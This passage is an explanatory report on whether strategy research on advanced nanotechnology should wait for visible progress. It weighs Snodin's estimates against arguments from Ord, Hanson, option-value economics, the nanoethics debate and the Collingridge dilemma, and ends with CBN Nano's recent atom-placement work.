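# Should strategy research on an advanced technology wait until progress is visible?

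## What is the question, and where did it arise?

Strategy research on a technology is the study of what the technology would do to the world and what people should do about it, as distinct from the work of building it. For example, an analyst who asks what governments should do once machines can place atoms by the trillion is doing strategy research, while a chemist who finds a way to put one atom exactly where she wants it is helping to build the technology.

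Work of this kind raises a problem of timing. Some technologies that could change the world a great deal seem to be decades off, and getting to them would probably take a long effort that outsiders could watch. If so, perhaps nobody needs to do the strategy research yet, and it can start when there are signs that the technology is on its way. Ben Snodin (2022), in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, asked whether this holds for advanced nanotechnology, a hypothetical technology for building things with molecule-sized machinery. ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good.)

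### What counts as strategy research

Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, writing for the research group Convergence, define strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". They place it between values research, which is about what to aim for, and tactics research, which is about how to carry out a plan already chosen. Under this scheme, how to divide money and people among several threats to humanity's survival is a strategic question, while how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments over AI is a tactical one. They acknowledge that the boundary is gradual. Their definition covers any large goal, but this report considers only the goal of making the arrival of one particular technology go well.

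Three examples from nanotechnology show what the work looks like. One is forecasting effects. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, tried to judge whether the best-described version of the technology would be good or bad for society overall, and wrote its total value as a sum:

V = G + ε + M + Σ + A + S + X

The terms stand for general material wealth, the environment, military affairs, other surveillance, artificial intelligence, space travel, and everything they had not thought of. They thought every term was too ambiguous to quantify, so they argued only about each term's sign and rough size. They also conceded that the sum leaves out interactions between the sectors.

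Another example is choosing which developments to encourage. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a short investigation by a grant-making organisation, ends with a list of open questions, including whether a funder could speed up some defensive technology that would neutralise the new weapons. A third example is preparing policy advice. Eric Drexler, the engineer who originated the idea of atomically precise manufacturing, suggested to Open Philanthropy that designers could restrict the machines to a range of products that excludes weapons. To turn that into advice for a government, someone would have to work out who inspects the machines and what stops people from building unrestricted ones.

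### Advanced nanotechnology and atomically precise manufacturing

Snodin uses the term "advanced nanotechnology" for future nanoscale machinery that could quickly and cheaply assemble small molecules into many kinds of high-performance product. The word "nanotechnology" now mostly refers to a loose group of research fields that deal with things between about 1 and 100 nanometres across, and most of that work is only slightly related to advanced nanotechnology. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and an atom is typically 0.1 to 0.2 nanometres wide.

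The most concrete proposal of this kind is atomically precise manufacturing (APM), which Drexler set out in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and again, with the physics, in *Nanosystems* (1992). He imagines a desktop-sized "nanofactory" that would take in simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. Inside, huge numbers of tiny devices, with their own motors and gearboxes, would grip the molecules and push them together in a set order, so that each one bonds where the design file specifies. In ordinary chemistry, by contrast, molecules drift in a liquid and meet by chance. Larger machines would then join the small parts into bigger ones, and so on up to everyday objects and more nanofactories.

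Snodin separates three things that discussions of APM tend to run together:

- *Core APM* is any system of atomically precise nanoscale machines that mechanically assembles small molecules into useful, atomically precise products. It already exists in nature: the ribosome, the part of a cell that joins amino acids into proteins, is an example.
- *Complex APM* is the elaborate engineered version, with very stiff parts working fast in a vacuum and feeding larger and larger assembly systems.
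- *Consequential APM* is complex APM that also delivers the economics. It makes a wide range of complex products for $1,000 a kilogram or less, and each kilogram of machinery turns out a kilogram of product in three days or less.

Drexler himself gives far more ambitious figures of about a dollar a kilogram and three hours. Advanced nanotechnology then means any technology that can make roughly what consequential APM could, whether or not it works the way Drexler proposed.

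The argument for such speed is that small, stiff parts moving tiny distances can repeat a motion very often, and that a great many of them fit in a small space. A cubic centimetre has room for a trillion assembly systems, each a thousand nanometres on a side.

A nanofactory, a machine that could make nearly anything, could make weapons. Open Philanthropy guessed that its most dangerous products would include new kinds of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium, since it could make them quickly from common materials and could also make more nanofactories. Small groups might then get hold of what only states have now, and states might race to develop the technology or attack a rival to stop it from doing so first. Nanofactories could also make computers cheaper and more powerful, which could bring forward transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural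 or industrial revolution did. Another possible danger is "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying machines consume the planet's resources. Drexler holds that this could not happen by accident, and he and most of the others Open Philanthropy consulted thought it a distant possibility or less pressing than the other dangers.

The same capacity might protect people. Snodin thinks it plausible that states would swap their most destructive weapons for ones that are more useful to them and less likely to end civilisation, and that communities cut off by a pandemic could make their own medical supplies. Umbrello and Baum expected large environmental gains, chiefly from cheap solar power and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and a gain from nuclear disarmament. They weighed these against violence by rogue actors and the effects on AI. They leaned towards a net benefit but drew no firm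 conclusion, which seems right because they did not quantify the effects. Snodin does not know whether he would rather hear that the technology was coming sooner or that it was coming later.

### Whether it could work at all

Scientists have disputed the feasibility of APM for decades without settling it. In 2006, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the idea in four pages at the request of Congress. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but would not rely on them to predict what real systems could do. Britain's Royal Society was dismissive, though its brief remarks seem to concern an older and looser version of the idea. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, attacked the proposal in a published exchange with Drexler, but none of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed described the exchange as conclusive.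 Two of those interviewees, the physicists Philip Moriarty and Richard Jones, had narrower doubts. Moriarty expected APM to work only with a limited range of materials, and Jones could not see how anyone would get from soft, protein-like machines to the hard ones in Drexler's designs.

For a long time there was little experimental evidence. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a sceptical survey by a computational physicist, describes the attempt to build with diamond that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. They hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Moriarty's group, the only experimental team in the project, gave up on diamond after ten months, having produced only a few poor images of the surface. The survey calls the whole line of research "fairly dead".

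It has since revived on a different material. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), including Freitas and Merkle, report building small carbon structures on silicon. The team, at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, stands tall molecules on a silicon sample, each carrying a pair of carbon atoms at its top. A hydrogen-coated silicon chip sits above them. The team knocks two hydrogen atoms off the chip to leave a reactive spot, brings the spot and a molecule slightly closer together on each try, and pulls them apart. The carbon pair stays on the chip. Transferring a single pair worked 184 times out of 197. The hardest step, which completed two four-atom chains side by side, worked 27 times out of 32. The largest pattern shown has 18 carbon atoms.

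This is real progress on the chemistry, but it is still a long way from a factory. The experiments ran at 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero, with an image taken after every small advance, whereas Drexler's designs call for more than a million operations a second from each device. At a success rate of 93% per placement, a run of a hundred placements without error correction would be perfect less than once in a thousand tries. The result makes core APM by human hands look more attainable, but gives much less support to the claim that the machinery could ever be fast and cheap.

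### Snodin's estimates

Snodin wrote his post as a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism. He had spent the equivalent of about nine months full-time thinking about the subject. His numbers are rough personal guesses, and he calls the timeline figures "very made up".

He puts the chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible in principle at between 20% and 70%, a wide range that reflects how uncertain he is. If it is feasible, his median date for its arrival is about 2110. The condition matters because someone who thinks the technology is probably impossible cannot have an unconditional median date for it. He gives a 1–2% chance that it arrives by 2040 without transformative AI coming first. Rethink Priorities' *A new database of nanotechnology strategy resources*, which he compiled later in 2022 with Marie Davidsen Buhl, repeats that figure.

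For the case where transformative AI comes first, he multiplies a 16% chance of such AI by 2040, a 50% chance that the nanotechnology is feasible, and a 40% chance that it follows before 2040 given the other two. The result is about 3%, which brings the total for both routes to 4–5%. He invites readers to substitute their own figures. Replacing the 16% with 60%, for instance, gives 12%, and earlier AI would presumably raise the 40% as well, since it would leave more years before 2040. He separates the two cases because he suspects that plans made now would be much less useful in a world that such AI had already transformed.

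One commenter on Snodin's post put the chance by 2040 below 1 in 10,000, arguing that the work needs several breakthroughs in a row from a small number of researchers whom nobody has much reason to fund. Snodin replied that 99.99% confidence is hard to justify, and that he mainly had in mind AI that falls short of transformative but still speeds up the science. Another commenter, who had once worked at a relevant startup, thought ten years might be enough for an organisation as competent as the Apollo programme with about a billion dollars. None of these guesses comes from a model, and the lowest probability is at least a hundred times smaller than Snodin's own. Still, everyone in the exchange agrees that the technology is not close at the present level of effort.

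### The argument for waiting

The idea that this work might be premature predates Snodin's post. In 2015, Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for waiting. The first was that policy research might have little effect until scientists agree on whether APM is feasible, and so "might better be left" until they do. The second was that waiting might be safe, because the people it interviewed believed that, short of a secret Manhattan Project, a close observer of the field was extremely unlikely to be surprised by a sudden leap. Open Philanthropy was not sure that waiting was safe, and its open questions included how much time there would be between early signs and deployment.

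The careers charity 80,000 Hours took up the point about signs in its profile *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*. One reason the profile gives against working on the problem now is that there would very likely be warning signs, such as companies forming around the technology, and people might be able to reduce the risks then without having prepared. It still recommends that at least two or three people work on the problem full time. The profile is hardly independent support, because it draws largely on Snodin's post and the Open Philanthropy investigation.

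Snodin put the question in a heading: "Could we wait until advanced nanotechnology is about to be developed?" The argument for answering yes goes like this:

1. Developing the technology will take many years.
2. Outsiders will see the development under way long before it is finished.
3. The strategy work can be finished between the first warning signs and the arrival of the technology.
4. So the strategy work can wait until the warning signs appear.

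Premises 1 and 2 are both necessary, because a long project could be hidden and a public one could be quick. Together they imply some warning time, the years between the first sign of the technology and its arrival. Premise 3 adds that this time is enough.

Most of the dispute is about premise 3. Some conceptual work may be serial, meaning that each step has to follow the one before, so hiring more people once the signs appear will not shorten it below some minimum. New researchers also need time to learn the subject before they can contribute, which uses up some of the warning time. Snodin raises both points. Premise 1 could fail if AI compresses decades of research into a few years, and premise 2 could fail if a government works in secret. There is also a gap between premises 2 and 3, because a sign is only useful if somebody recognises it and acts.

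Another kind of objection accepts all three premises but denies that the conclusion follows. Snodin suspects there is value in being among the first to act when progress picks up. Umbrello and Baum cite the philosopher Rebecca Roache for the related point that a young field is easier to govern than one with established institutions and careers. If that is right, strategy work could be finished before the technology arrives and still be too late to change much.

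Also, the conclusion is only that the work *can* wait, meaning that delay does little harm. Whether it *should* wait depends on what people gain by the delay, such as better information or time for more urgent problems.

"Waiting" can also mean more than one thing. Waiting completely would mean that nobody studies the technology or watches for it, which is hard to reconcile with the argument for waiting, since that argument relies on somebody noticing the signs. The opposite extreme is full-scale work now, with as many researchers as one would want if the technology were expected soon. A middle option is to do a little now, with a few people keeping watch and doing foundational work, the early work on concepts, questions and forecasts on which later research builds. If premises 1 to 3 are true, they are strong reasons against full-scale work. The objections about serial work and training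 time may require only a small early start, unless the chain of steps turns out to be very long.

Snodin's answer is to do a relatively small amount of foundational work now, monitor progress carefully, and be ready to move a lot of effort into the area if that comes to seem important.

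## Why might strategy research be worth more if it is done later?

Even if strategy research can wait without much harm, delaying it still requires a reason, and several writers have offered one. Most of them had AI, land or business investment in mind, but their reasoning also applies to other technologies that are distant and poorly understood, such as advanced nanotechnology.

### Nearsightedness

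The philosopher Toby Ord gave one such reason in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford group that studied how to choose among good causes. He asked when people should work on existential risks, which are threats of human extinction or of another disaster from which humanity could never recover. He observed that the further away a threat is in time, the harder it is to tell what it will look like, how likely it is and what anyone could do about it. He calls this nearsightedness.

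Ord imagines someone who thinks AI is the largest of these risks and spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. Her work could lose its value in four ways. AI might turn out not to be the most serious risk. She might have picked the wrong part of the problem, perhaps because policy would have done more good than technical research. Mainstream AI researchers might have done the same work anyway. Or later tools might have made the work much easier. Ord faults her for leaving herself exposed to bad luck when she could have waited until she knew more, not for failing to foresee any of this.

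Some early worry about nanotechnology was also misdirected. In 1986 Drexler described the grey goo scenario, in which self-copying machines multiply out of control, and it dominated public discussion for years. By 2004 he accepted that nanoscale manufacturing does not need self-copying machines, so governments could prohibit them. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics* (2011), think grey goo probably took up attention that would have done far more good on questions such as whether nanomaterials are toxic. Anyone who spent the 1990s working out how to contain runaway replicators was probably working on what Ord would call the wrong part of the problem.

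Ord guesses that specific research done now could plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He does not derive the figure, but a simple calculation gives a similar one. Suppose early work has a 50% chance of addressing the right risk, the same chance of addressing the right part of it, and the same chance of not duplicating what others would do anyway, and that later tools would double a researcher's speed. Early work would then be worth a sixteenth as much as later work, or about 6%. If each of the four factors is 80% instead of 50%, the result is about 41%. The discount therefore depends heavily on how nearsighted one thinks people are. Both calculations also assume that later researchers would make none of these mistakes, which favors later research.

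Ord was thinking of a gap of 25 to 35 years, because experts at the time expected human-level AI in about 2040 or 2050, and he thought that was long enough to make nearsightedness a large problem. For advanced nanotechnology, early research is most valuable in the unlikely cases where the technology comes soon, and in those cases the researcher is looking 15 or 20 years ahead. Nearsightedness is therefore a smaller problem than it would seem from Snodin's median date, which is about 2110 if the technology is feasible. If it does arrive in 2110, research done today hardly matters, since people will have decades in which to do it again.

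Ord thinks several kinds of work are worth more when done early, including "course setting" (checking whether the whole effort is heading the right way), self-improvement such as training, and growth in people and money. He guesses that work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value if done now. He also accepts that work with many successive stages may have to start sooner, and he allows some early research on specific risks if it helps to show whether a risk is credible or gives the subject enough academic standing to attract others. So his discount applies mainly to detailed work, such as drafting inspection rules for nanofactories, and much less to asking whether nanofactories are worth working on at all. Much of what Snodin calls foundational work is of the second kind.

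### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued for waiting in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He said that AI would deserve a fair bit of effort at some point, but that the time had not come. He expected human-level AI to be at least a century away, which now looks far too long. But his reasons for waiting can still apply to any technology that really is distant.

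He thinks people should wait partly because they will know more later, and in particular because useful anticipation usually needs a concrete design. Before a large nuclear plant goes into service, engineers study the plans and ask what would happen if a certain pipe burst, a certain strut broke, or both. If the result would be bad, they change the design. Most of the failures they study never happen, so this is real foresight, but it depends on having the plans. Cars required less foresight because each crash is small and local, so people could wait to see some crashes before working out what to do about them.

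APM fits this argument awkwardly, because the proposal is unusually detailed for something that does not exist. Snodin calls it "remarkably concrete" and extremely useful to analyse. However, what people eventually build may differ from the proposal. Snodin allows that the real machines might be less stiff, or might rely less on mechanical positioning. Nobody can learn from *Nanosystems* what a regulator would want to know, such as how big the first working factories will be, which scarce inputs they will need and how many firms will be able to make them.

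Hanson's other main reason, in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), is that money invested now instead of spent on analysis pays for far more analysis later. At a return of 3% a year above inflation, a fund doubles in about 23 years and grows twelvefold by 2110. Researchers' pay would probably rise too, but if it rose 1.5% a year faster than prices, the fund could still pay for between three and four times as many researchers in 2110 as today.

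That is a large gain, but only if someone sets the money aside. A foundation that declines to fund nanotechnology strategy this year will normally spend the money on something else, such as malaria or AI safety, so its gain from waiting is whatever that other spending achieves.

Hanson's interviewers suggested that people could usefully start building a field of researchers even if AI was far off. He asked them to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. He said people should build a field just before they need to use it, and that being off by a factor of ten or a thousand is "crazy".

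The example counts less against nanotechnology strategy than it seems to. Nobody in the year 1000 could have described a nuclear weapon, but Drexler published the basic idea of a nanofactory in 1986. The gap in time is also much smaller. If a field takes roughly ten years to build, Hanson's test rules out starting when the need is a century or more away. Snodin's median is 84 years away, just under that limit, and the cases where the technology arrives by 2040 are well under it.

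*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), a blog post, criticises a version of the example set in 1500. It grants that people in 1500 could not have planned how to control twentieth-century organisations and weapons, but argues that they were not facing something far cleverer than its makers, likely to arrive within a decade or two, and likely to wipe out humanity if its makers could not control it. Hanson replied in the comments that the machine's eventual intelligence could not explain why its owners had failed to notice and control it while it was still weak. The post's argument is much weaker for nanotechnology, which is unlikely to arrive that soon and for which extinction is only one of many possible outcomes.

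Hanson allows an exception to his advice. If a technology could appear suddenly, in one place, already too powerful for anyone to influence, people can only prepare beforehand. Since they cannot tell when it will come, they have to start now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made this argument about an AI system that rapidly improves itself. Hanson agrees that the conclusion follows from the scenario but thinks the scenario is unlikely.

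Hanson thinks a lot depends on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large jumps. If a technology with an expected wait of 200 years depends on one great discovery that could come at any time, it has about a 1 in 200 chance of arriving each year, and a nearly 7% chance of arriving within the next 14 years. If it depends on thousands of small improvements, the wait will be close to 200 years, perhaps give or take 10%, and the chance of it arriving within 14 years is practically nil.

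Hanson thinks most progress comes in small steps. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total gain. Citations to academic papers follow the same pattern in every field, and the few most cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations.

A need for breakthroughs does not by itself make an early arrival likely. Suppose that advanced nanotechnology needs four major discoveries, one after another, each with an average wait of 50 years. The average total wait is 200 years, and the chance that all four arrive within 14 years is only about 1 in 5,000. The commenter who told Snodin that the odds of arrival by 2040 were less than 1 in 10,000 reasoned this way. Hanson's exception would apply if a working nanofactory needed only one more discovery, but nobody in the debate over feasibility seems to believe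 that.

Even Hanson does not think everyone should wait. He says someone has to keep checking whether the time has come, and only people who know something about the subject can do that. For AI, he thought a dozen people could be fine, and he did not object to small groups exploring unlikely scenarios. He worried more about the many thousands of enthusiasts, whose premature alarm might make the public ignore a later warning. Snodin guessed that nanotechnology strategy had occupied between zero and half a full-time researcher over the previous five years. That is well below the dozen Hanson thought could be fine for AI, which he expected to be at least a century away.

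### The value of keeping the option open

Economists have a general account of why it can be better to put off a decision. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out a version for land development in 1974. Someone who builds a dam in a wild valley cannot restore the valley afterward. If people are going to learn more about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone has extra value because they can use what they learn to decide whether to build later. Arrow and Fisher showed that this is true even for someone who does not mind taking risks.

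Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to firms in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that expects a new factory to make a profit may still do better by waiting, because once it builds the factory, it loses the chance to see how the market turns out before deciding. Option value is what people gain by keeping a decision open until they know more.

For strategy research, suppose that a programme costs 4 and produces benefits worth 10 if the technology proves feasible, and nothing otherwise. The chance that it is feasible is one half. A funder can start now, or wait to find out and pay only if the answer is yes:

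Start now: 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1

Wait: 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 3

Waiting is better than starting now because, half the time, the funder learns that the technology is impossible and keeps the 4 it would have spent. Starting now is still worth more than it costs, so a funder who didn't consider waiting would go ahead.

Delay may also cost something. If it destroys a share *d* of the benefit, waiting is worth 0.5 × (10 × (1 − *d*) − 4), or 3 − 5*d*. That falls to 1 when *d* is 0.4, so waiting wins unless delay destroys more than 40% of the benefit. More generally, if the chance of feasibility is *p*, the cost is *C* and the benefit is *B*, waiting beats starting now when

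*d* < (1 − *p*) × *C* / (*p* × *B*)

The answer is sensitive to *p*. At 70%, the top of Snodin's range for feasibility, waiting is worse than starting now if delay destroys more than about 17% of the benefit. At 20%, the bottom of his range, starting now is worth 0.2 × 10 − 4 = −2, so the funder should not start now, however much of the benefit delay would destroy, because doing nothing would be better.

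However, strategy research differs from damming a valley because the funder can stop after a year and keep whatever the researchers have found, though not get the money back. A more serious problem is that in the example, the answer turns up by itself. That is roughly true of feasibility, since chemists will carry on placing atoms on silicon whether or not anyone studies policy. But people will not learn much about questions like whether governments could verify a ban on nanofactories that make weapons unless somebody works on them.

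Option value can favour an early start when the research produces the information. Dixit and Pindyck discuss firms that can find out what a project will cost only by beginning it, which gives them an extra reason to begin. In the example, suppose a preliminary study costing 0.5 would show straight away whether the technology is feasible. The funder pays for the study and then spends the 4 only if the answer is yes, so this plan is worth 0.5 × (10 − 4) − 0.5 = 2.5. That is better than starting the whole programme now, and better than waiting if delay would destroy more than 10% of the benefit. After decades of argument, no cheap study is going to settle whether APM is feasible. But a study that only narrowed the uncertainty, or showed that some line of strategy research was pointless, would still be worth something.

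Snodin applies the idea of waiting for information to developing the technology, where it fits better. He thinks people should avoid speeding up the technology because its effects could be very bad, a faster pace might be hard to reverse, and they have the option of waiting to learn more. This is much closer to Arrow and Fisher's valley. It is a reason to delay building advanced nanotechnology, and the delay achieves more if somebody uses it to study the consequences. Strategy research and development are not completely separate, though, since the research might draw attention, and then money, to the technology.

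### The quarrel over speculative nanoethics

Philosophers had argued about whether it was too early to study advanced nanotechnology well before Snodin took up the question. In *If and Then*, Alfred Nordmann (2007) accused many of his colleagues of a recurring error in reasoning. They begin with an "if", a technology that might one day exist, and move to a "then", a consequence that people must prepare for at once, dropping the "if" along the way. One of his examples, which he attributes to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, is the argument that if molecular manufacturing (another name for APM) is achievable within 20 to 50 years, then we need to prepare for an age of global abundance and reorganise our economies.

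Nordmann also shows how citing a trend can obscure the "if". According to draft minutes from a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, patients could send 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute a few years later, and at a similar rate of progress the devices might match the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann saw no reason to expect the trend to continue, because spelling out words by concentrating hard is different from transmitting thoughts.

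He also argues that ethical concern is scarce and that people should not waste it on incredible futures. In 2007 he wanted ethicists to look instead at deep-brain stimulation, which was already changing patients' moods, and at new materials and the spread of radio tags. He contrasts the debate about nanotechnology with the one about global warming, in which people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthroughs, and then looked for remedies.

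The point about the vanishing "if" works against people who forget the probability, but not against someone who states it. Snodin gives the technology a 4–5% chance of arriving by 2040 and claims only that this is enough to justify a small effort. Nordmann would probably still object, because he dislikes the move from "nobody can rule it out" to "we should take it seriously", and he thinks people confuse what the laws of physics permit with what engineers can build. Snodin's estimate of feasibility is somewhat open to both complaints. It concerns what a sufficiently advanced civilisation could build in principle, and one of his reasons for it is that no one has shown the technology to be impossible. The scarcity argument concerns how much attention to give the technology, and half a researcher's time on nanotechnology strategy does not deprive the study of deep-brain stimulation of the attention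 it needs.

Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. As King and colleagues reconstruct her main argument, some speculative possibilities may bring great harm or great good, and people ought to work out which are which so that they can avoid the harms and pursue the goods. This takes ethical analysis, so people ought to consider the ethics of future possibilities. Roache adds that people take very unlikely dangers seriously when the stakes are high enough. For example, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, went to court over the possibility that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. She also warns that if nobody thinks about the ethics until the problems arrive, scientists may waste resources on solutions that turn out to be morally unacceptable.

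King and colleagues, who mostly side with Nordmann, accept that some speculative possibilities may matter a great deal. But they argue that nobody can tell which ones without examining them all, and that there are too few ethicists to do so. This objection does not seem very strong, because people can sort possibilities with a rough first look, and several groups have already given APM at least that much. King and colleagues would rather have ethicists focus on what is most morally significant and most likely to happen. Since this counts moral significance as well as likelihood, their position is not far from that of Roache, who concluded that speculation is a red herring and that what matters is concentrating on whatever is most valuable.

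Roache's argument doesn't rule out waiting, though, because it shows that a possibility can deserve attention, but not that it deserves attention now. Someone could accept the whole argument and still put off research on APM until 2060.

King and colleagues themselves provide better evidence for starting early. The Human Genome Project spent 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions. In 1999 Francis Collins, who led the project, imagined a doctor in 2010 using a patient's genetic tests to prescribe drugs that would prevent heart disease, which was far too optimistic. King and colleagues still judge that the early work on ethics was worthwhile, because it helped people write suitable guidelines and laws. They credit the limited scope of the speculation and its close ties to the science. Strategy research on APM has much weaker ties to any existing science, so it might not have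 the same success.

The German philosopher Armin Grunwald took a middle position in 2010 and developed it in a later book chapter. He thinks speculation has a place in reflection on future technologies if people make clear what sort of knowledge about the future it relies on. But he says it is not applied ethics and proposes calling it "explorative philosophy". An opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School similarly argues that imagined, idealised technologies can teach people something theoretical but cannot support practical recommendations. Brey (2012) explains why this limit is strictest early in a technology's development. While scientists are still working on basic techniques, nobody may know what devices will result, so reflection on the consequences can be wholly speculative.

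Theoretical work can still be worth doing early. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, a 2011 paper by the philosopher Diane Michelfelder, suggests that speculation can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise overlook. On this view, researchers studying APM early could sensibly ask what would make one nanofactory more dangerous than another, but it would be too soon for them to draft an inspection treaty.

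That seems roughly right, although the line between theory and practice is less sharp than the Oxford Martin piece makes it. Snodin makes a practical recommendation, not to speed up the technology yet, without knowing what the machines will look like.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The arguments for waiting mostly concern knowledge, which grows over time, but people's influence over a technology tends to shrink. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology policy, described the resulting problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). He argued that people can control a technology in its early stages, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". For example, a town can choose another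 plan cheaply before it grows up around the car, but not once it has suburbs, garages and thousands of commuters.

Collingridge's argument is the main general reply to the case for waiting. In the option-value example, *d* was a fixed share of the benefit. If Collingridge is right, *d* rises as firms, governments and customers commit to the technology, and it may pass 40% before anyone is sure what the technology will do.

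But the dilemma can also be a reason not to start too early. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes Collingridge as writing, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". That is very close to Ord's nearsightedness. Suppose that the value of a piece of strategy research is what people know multiplied by what they can still change, and that knowledge rises steadily from 10% to 100% while influence falls steadily from 100% to 10%. Research at either end is then worth 10% of the ideal, while research halfway through is worth about 30%. These numbers are invented, and a sudden loss of influence would make the best date earlier, but they show why the dilemma can count against both very early and very late research.

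Collingridge's own solution was to make choices that people could correct later, rather than to forecast better. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite his dilemma much more often than they engage with this proposal. He recommended keeping several technical options open, so as not to depend on any one of them, and favouring systems that still perform tolerably when people have made mistakes. Many small plants, for instance, leave more room for changes of course than a few huge ones with specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling add that avoiding big mistakes may require knowledge about a whole class of similar decisions, which people can have before they know how the particular technology works. This makes early strategy research look more promising than Nordmann would allow, since people already know a good deal about how arms control and safety standards fail.

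Timing could matter for Drexler's proposal to restrict what nanofactories can make. If designers build the restriction into the first machines, and those machines make the next ones, the restriction can spread with them. If unrestricted machines spread first, someone has to find and disable them while they may be making more. To include the restriction from the start, designers need the strategy work to be done beforehand.

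Snodin suspects that there is value in being among the first to act, which is also a reason to prepare early. When a neglected subject suddenly becomes important, officials and journalists look for people who already understand it, and at first they find very few. Those few can influence which projects get money and which rules seem reasonable. Somebody who starts learning the subject only when progress becomes visible will probably miss this period, so waiting until then would give up most of the advantage. Nobody has measured how large the advantage is. Being first could also do harm, because people who act on poor information may establish bad rules that are hard to remove.

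Hanson accepts that arguments of this form can work, but he wants specifics. He told AI Impacts in an interview that people should normally wait until a thing has shown itself "in a substantial form", and that anyone who wants to start sooner should point to unusual early leverage or an early choice that matters. He agrees that such choices exist. For example, two states that realise they could build a new weapon may both do better by agreeing not to build it. But he doubts that anyone could have prepared such an agreement centuries before the weapon was conceivable.

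For advanced nanotechnology, the best candidate for such a choice is probably the restriction on the first nanofactories. To satisfy Hanson, someone would have to show roughly when designers must decide on the restriction and why they could not add it later. A factory that can make weapons would presumably come after a long series of simpler machines. If those machines appear slowly and in public, there may be time to prepare the restriction after the first one, but if they appear quickly or in secret, the people who need to prepare it may not know that they should already have started.

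## Would progress be visible, and would people act on it?

The argument for waiting depends on people seeing early signs of progress. Snodin thinks such signs are likely. He imagines that it would typically be "extremely obvious for many years" that people were trying to build advanced nanotechnology. The field might look a bit like AI did when he wrote in 2022, with prominent companies and many university groups working on it. He thinks a secret government programme like the Manhattan Project is possible but very unlikely. Even then, informed people would probably notice that the relevant academics had suddenly stopped publishing.

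His main reason is that the engineering looks very hard. He guesses that researchers came perhaps a tenth of the way to APM in the 35 years before he wrote. At that rate the rest would take 315 years, so his median date of about 2110 assumes that the work speeds up. The first steps also have few commercial uses, which gives companies little reason to pay for them. The shortest estimates Open Philanthropy heard in 2015 came from Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. They thought a decade might be enough, but only with substantial investment and agreement on the route, and outsiders would probably notice both.

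Snodin lists three main ways he could be wrong. The engineering might be far easier than it looks, most likely because of quick progress with scanning probe microscopes, which use a very fine tip to image and move single atoms. AI that falls short of transformative might greatly speed up the relevant sciences. Finally, transformative AI might speed up technology in general, in which case, he writes, "all bets are off".

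### Early arrival and short warning

Snodin also points out that if the technology arrives within about 20 years, progress will probably have been surprisingly fast, so there will probably have been less warning than usual. This weakens his reassurance, because early strategy research matters most if the technology arrives that soon.

A small example shows how strong this selection effect can be. Suppose there is a 90% chance that progress is slow. In that case the technology has a 1% chance of arriving within 20 years, and it gives 15 years' warning. There is a 10% chance that progress is fast, which means a 40% chance of arrival within 20 years and only 5 years' warning. The chances of an early arrival are then:

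Slow progress: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9%

Fast progress: 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%

The total of 4.9% is close to Snodin's own figure for arrival by 2040. Fast progress has only a 10% chance overall, but it accounts for 82% of the chance of early arrival. The average warning time is 14 years overall, but just under 7 years if the technology arrives within 20. Someone who prepares for early arrival but expects 14 years of warning will therefore have about half that time if it happens.

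The same example partly supports waiting. If even fast progress gives five years' warning, and people would recognize the signs, then seeing none yet means the technology will not arrive in the next five years. But recent work on APM suggests that recognizing the signs is harder than it sounds.

### What outsiders could see of the work on APM

CBN Nano Technologies, the Ottawa company that placed carbon pairs on silicon in 2026, has existed since 2017. Its sister company, Canadian Bank Note, prints currency and passports. In July 2019 the Canadian government put C$40 million into the C$220 million project. The government's press release, *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019), called it the first attempt anywhere at atomically precise manufacturing on a commercial scale. The Ottawa Business Journal's *Ottawa nano-tech firm lands $40M from feds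 to manufacture better bills* reported that the firm had about 70 staff and expected nearly 300 within several years. An executive at Canadian Bank Note told the paper, "we've become kind of a stealth technology company". He hoped to show within a year or two that the manufacturing was possible.

The funding, hiring plans and goal were public in 2019, but the main laboratory results came out much later. The preprint introducing the company's molecular tools appeared in August 2025, when a staff member announced it in Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025). The papers on moving individual atoms followed over the next ten months.

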